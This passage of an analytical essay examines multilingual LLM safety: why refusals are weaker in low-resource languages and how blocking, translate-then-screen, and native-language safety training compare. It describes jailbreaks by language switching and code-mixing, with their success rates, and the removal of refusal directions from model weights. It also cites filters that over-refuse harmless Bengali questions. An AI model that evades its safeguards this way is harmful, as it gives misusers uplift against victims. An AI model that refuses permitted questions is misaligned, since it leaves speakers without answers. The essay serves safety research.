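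*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) calls multilingual safety a "fairness and participation issue". Participation here means that communities should help define harm. The paper describes a study covering 11 cultures, in which models that looked safe by standard toxicity scores still gave replies that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. In another study it describes, researchers corrected individual facts inside trained models, and corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A company could therefore fix a dangerous error for its English-speaking users and leave it in place for Tamil speakers.

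The moral argument is stronger than some of the evidence behind it. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that their main figures come mostly from Shen and colleagues' 2024 paper and need replication. They also open with a claim about GPT-5 but cite the same paper, which tested GPT-4. To show lost usefulness, they cite a 20-point drop in how often GPT-4 followed instructions, but that figure comes from its replies to harmful requests, so it is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Banerjee and colleagues rely on four studies from their own group.

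In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) provide better evidence of a double burden. They copied four open models and removed the refusal direction from each copy's weights. The originals and the copies answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, and a model judge picked the more helpful reply from each pair. The "safety cost" in a language is the share of comparisons won by the modified copy. If the copy won 50% of the time in English and 58% in Thai, the safety cost would be 8 percentage points higher for Thai speakers.

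In most of the non-English results, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did in English, and in most of them it also reduced harmful answers by less. Refusals explained only part of this loss. Even when the model answered both with and without safety training, the safety-trained version tended to give less practical detail. Yoon and colleagues tested Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, none of which is low-resource by share of Common Crawl, so the loss for Hausa or Javanese speakers could be larger or different.

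### Misusers and victims

A man in Dhaka who asks in Bengali how to commit fraud gets more help than an English speaker would, because refusals are weaker in Bengali. Most requests in AdvBench and MultiJail are of this kind, so a high unsafe rate on these tests does not in itself mean that the person typing is worse off.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to people who ask about harming themselves, whom the answer puts in danger, or to people who ask an innocent question and get bad advice. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla study, tested three models in English and Farsi on 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask. A Farsi-speaking researcher rated the answers on a five-point scale, and all three models scored lower in Farsi, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The test was small and relied on a single rater, but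 the questions are realistic and the stakes are high. In one question, an Iranian in Milan asks for the deadline to appeal a rejected claim. The models gave deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers were inconsistent.

A refusal would not have helped this person, and counting refusals would not have revealed the problem. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that refusal tests miss a model's agreement with a dangerous premise.

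The other people at risk are the targets of misuse. A fraudster who writes in Bengali will often look for victims who read Bengali, so weak refusals in a language can harm its speakers even when the person asking is one of them. Social media offers a precedent. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. The comparison is loose, because chatbots answer one person at a time and don't spread posts, but it shows how poor safety coverage can harm people who don't use the system.

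A second weakness of the coverage reading is that translated hostile prompts don't show what ordinary speakers ask. Yong and colleagues called for tests with natural input from speakers. Without such tests, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the same request gets worse treatment in Bengali than in English. That is unfair even if few people send the request, but a developer with a limited budget could reasonably want to know how many people it affects before putting it ahead of other problems.

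Tests that use machine-translated prompts may also underestimate the problem. Marx and Dunaiski found that replacing machine translations with human ones raised the unsafe rate by a relative 12% in Xhosa and 313% in Zulu, roughly quadrupling the Zulu rate. Refusals might therefore fail more often for a fluent speaker than for an attacker with a translation tool. The comparison isn't settled, since Deng and colleagues found slightly more unsafe answers with machine translation when they tested ChatGPT in 2023.

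Code-mixing has been described as both an attack technique and a coverage gap. The Frontier Model Forum lists it as an attack method. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) also present it as one in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, and their test requests combined almost eight languages on average, more than people mix in conversation. But they found that mixing just two languages, as many people do every day, also raised the rate of harmful answers. Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and 69% in mixed language, and that the weakness also appears in text written by ordinary users.

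### The same request from three people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Bengali how to secretly read another person's private messages. The chatbot gives instructions, though it refuses the same question in English. Three different people might have asked the question.

| | A man in London who tried English first | A man in Dhaka | A woman in Dhaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the language? | He did, to get around the refusal | Nobody, since he speaks Bengali | Nobody, since she speaks Bengali |
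| What did the user intend? | To spy on his girlfriend | To spy on his wife | To find out whether her husband is spying on her |
| Who is harmed? | His girlfriend | His wife | She is, if she gets no useful reply |
| Which repair would count? | Anything that makes the Bengali version fail | A refusal in Bengali | A reply in Bengali that explains how to check her phone |

The man in London fits the attack reading, and the woman in Dhaka fits the coverage reading. The man in Dhaka is harder to classify. He misused the chatbot but did nothing to evade its safeguards, and his wife is less safe because they work better in English.

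The chatbot can't tell these people apart because it receives only the sentence. A safety test can't either, and would record a harmful answer in all three cases. A reply that withholds the spying instructions and explains how to detect spying would work for all three. To produce that reply, the model has to understand the question in Bengali, recognize the possible harm and write something useful.

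### Three repairs compared

A developer could block every language it has not tested, which would work quite well against attackers but leave speakers of those languages with no answers at all. In Yong and colleagues' 2023 test, an attacker who could try all twelve languages would have got a harmful answer to at least 79% of requests. If OpenAI had blocked the four low-resource languages, that rate would have fallen to between 22% and 33%. (The medium-resource languages alone gave 22% and the high-resource languages 11%, and the paper doesn't report how many requests succeeded in both groups.) For Zulu speakers, the unsafe rate would have fallen from 53% to zero, but the over-refusal rate would have risen to 100%.

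Filters that try to block only suspicious messages can have nearly the same effect. One type measures perplexity, or how unlikely a text is according to a language model, on the assumption that attacks look odd. Mustafa and Wu report that such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed language. The filters misclassified unfamiliar languages as attacks. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, warn more generally that raising a filter's sensitivity in a low-resource language silences more of its speakers unless the filter has the data to tell harm from ordinary speech.

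Blocking is sometimes defensible. A small medical service that can't check its answers in Hausa may do less harm by saying so and directing people to a clinic than by guessing. But Lucas and colleagues point out that refusals push people toward less regulated alternatives. A Hausa speaker turned away by a leading chatbot might try a small open model, and the harmful Hausa answers in the clinical test described earlier came from the small models.

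Some model developers declare languages unsupported but don't stop the model from answering requests in them. According to Meta, Llama 4 supports 12 languages for text, and other developers may fine-tune it for more. Its model card puts use in unsupported languages out of scope, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' terms. The Llama 3.1 card, which NVIDIA hosts, has a similar clause. Yet Llama 3.1 refused only a third of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, none of which it supports. Developers can learn from the clause what Meta has not promised, but people using their chatbots will probably never read it.

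Translating messages into English before screening them keeps the service open and can make a good English filter useful for languages it can't otherwise screen. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which WildGuard, an English-only guard model, had an F1 score of 79% on Singlish but only 2% on Tamil.

Lucas and colleagues object that translation adds cost and delay, loses the cultural context needed to judge harm, gives attackers another component to target and makes English the standard for judging every other language. Their cost figure is weak support because it compares the price of processing the same content in different scripts, which users would pay with or without a translation step. The loss of context is more serious, and it affects native speakers more than attackers. If an attacker uses software to translate an English request, software can also turn it back into something close to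 the original, but a native speaker may use slang or a local euphemism that doesn't survive translation. Yoo and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared mixed-language requests built from human and machine translations. The human versions got more harmful answers from five of six models, by 2 to 8 percentage points, with almost no difference for the sixth. Yoo and colleagues suspected that machine translation made the requests more direct and so easier to recognize.

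Screening also can't improve the answers. It might block a harmful reply to the woman in Dhaka, but she still wouldn't learn how to check her phone. And a filter may miss bad advice. In the Mozilla test, a guard model that couldn't check facts rated a reply about the asylum appeal as fully compliant, factual and safe.

Native-language safety training is the only one of the three repairs that could give her what she needs, but it is slow, and the results described earlier were mixed. Like Shen and colleagues, Lucas and colleagues see pretraining as the bottleneck, and they want safety built in at that stage. Their own experiment with training after pretraining is more encouraging. The 20 guard models they tested averaged 67.1% accuracy on 50 dialects of English, against 82.8% on standard American English. Training on dialect data almost eliminated the average gap, although the trained models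 still missed harmful content about 6 percentage points more often in six of the dialect communities. Training may achieve less for Hausa, which shares far less vocabulary with standard English than these dialects do.

Even successful training raises the question of whose standards the model learns. The method in *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) uses English refusals as its anchor, and the paper acknowledges that this could impose English-centred norms on other cultures. Lucas and colleagues would apply universal rules to harms such as weapons instructions and let communities define local ones, such as caste slurs. But someone has to speak for each community, and governments may claim that role. Lucas and colleagues cite Freedom House's finding that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech.

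| Repair | English-speaking attacker | Native speaker with a harmless question | Native speaker in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the language | Fails in that language, but can try others | Gets no answer | Gets no answer |
| Translate, then screen in English | Often fails | Gets an answer, unless the filter misreads the question | May avoid a harmful reply, but gets no better one |
| Native-language safety training | Fails more often in the languages covered | Gets an answer, if training doesn't cause over-refusal | Can get a safe and useful reply |

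### What the label changes

Someone worried about attackers will report the combined rate, while someone worried about speakers will report an unsafe rate and an over-refusal rate for each language. Lucas and colleagues want developers to also publish the gap between English and the worst-served language. Sabadin and colleagues want the gap between the best- and worst-served communities to be a headline result. They found that when only false alarms (harmless messages wrongly flagged) are reported, a language that a filter handles badly can look like the most fairly treated one. A filter that can't process a language may flag nothing in it, and so raise no false alarms.

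They also warn that chance inflates the gap. Suppose a model has a true unsafe rate of 10% in each of seven languages, and a tester sends 100 requests in each. Chance alone would put the best and worst languages about 8 percentage points apart on average. With 1,000 requests in each language, the average gap would be under 3 points. A tester who sends too few requests could therefore wrongly accuse a developer of unfairness.

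The label also affects which failures count as severe. If developers applied the Frontier Model Forum's test of uplift to everyday harms, a vague Scots Gaelic outline of a crime would count as nearly harmless. So would advice to a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy, because it doesn't help an attacker. But the Mozilla researchers cite that advice as an example of an unsafe answer, since it could expose the person to arrest or deportation.

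The two views also lead to different priorities for repairs. Suppose OpenAI had fixed only Zulu after the 2023 test, lowering its unsafe rate from 53% to the English level of about 1%. If success in each language was independent, an attacker's combined success rate across the four low-resource languages would have fallen from 84% to 66%. Fixing one language helps its speakers much more than it hinders an attacker who can switch to another. Fixing Bengali, which is not one of the four, would have helped hundreds of millions of people without lowering the 84%.

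If refusals fail because of a coverage gap, developers still have to decide which languages to fix first. Bengali comes before Zulu if they go by number of speakers, since it has many times more, but Zulu comes first if they start with the worst-served group. Lucas and colleagues use both principles without choosing between them. They would begin with about 20 languages in which many people already use AI, but they also want developers judged on their worst language.

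The two readings also suggest different approaches to publishing results. Security researchers often keep a weakness private until the developer has fixed it. People concerned with fairness want results for every language made public, so that speakers can decide whether to trust a chatbot and can press for improvements. But those results would also show attackers which languages to try. A developer could delay publication until it had fixed its weakest languages, but in the meantime the speakers of those languages, who most need the results, couldn't see them.
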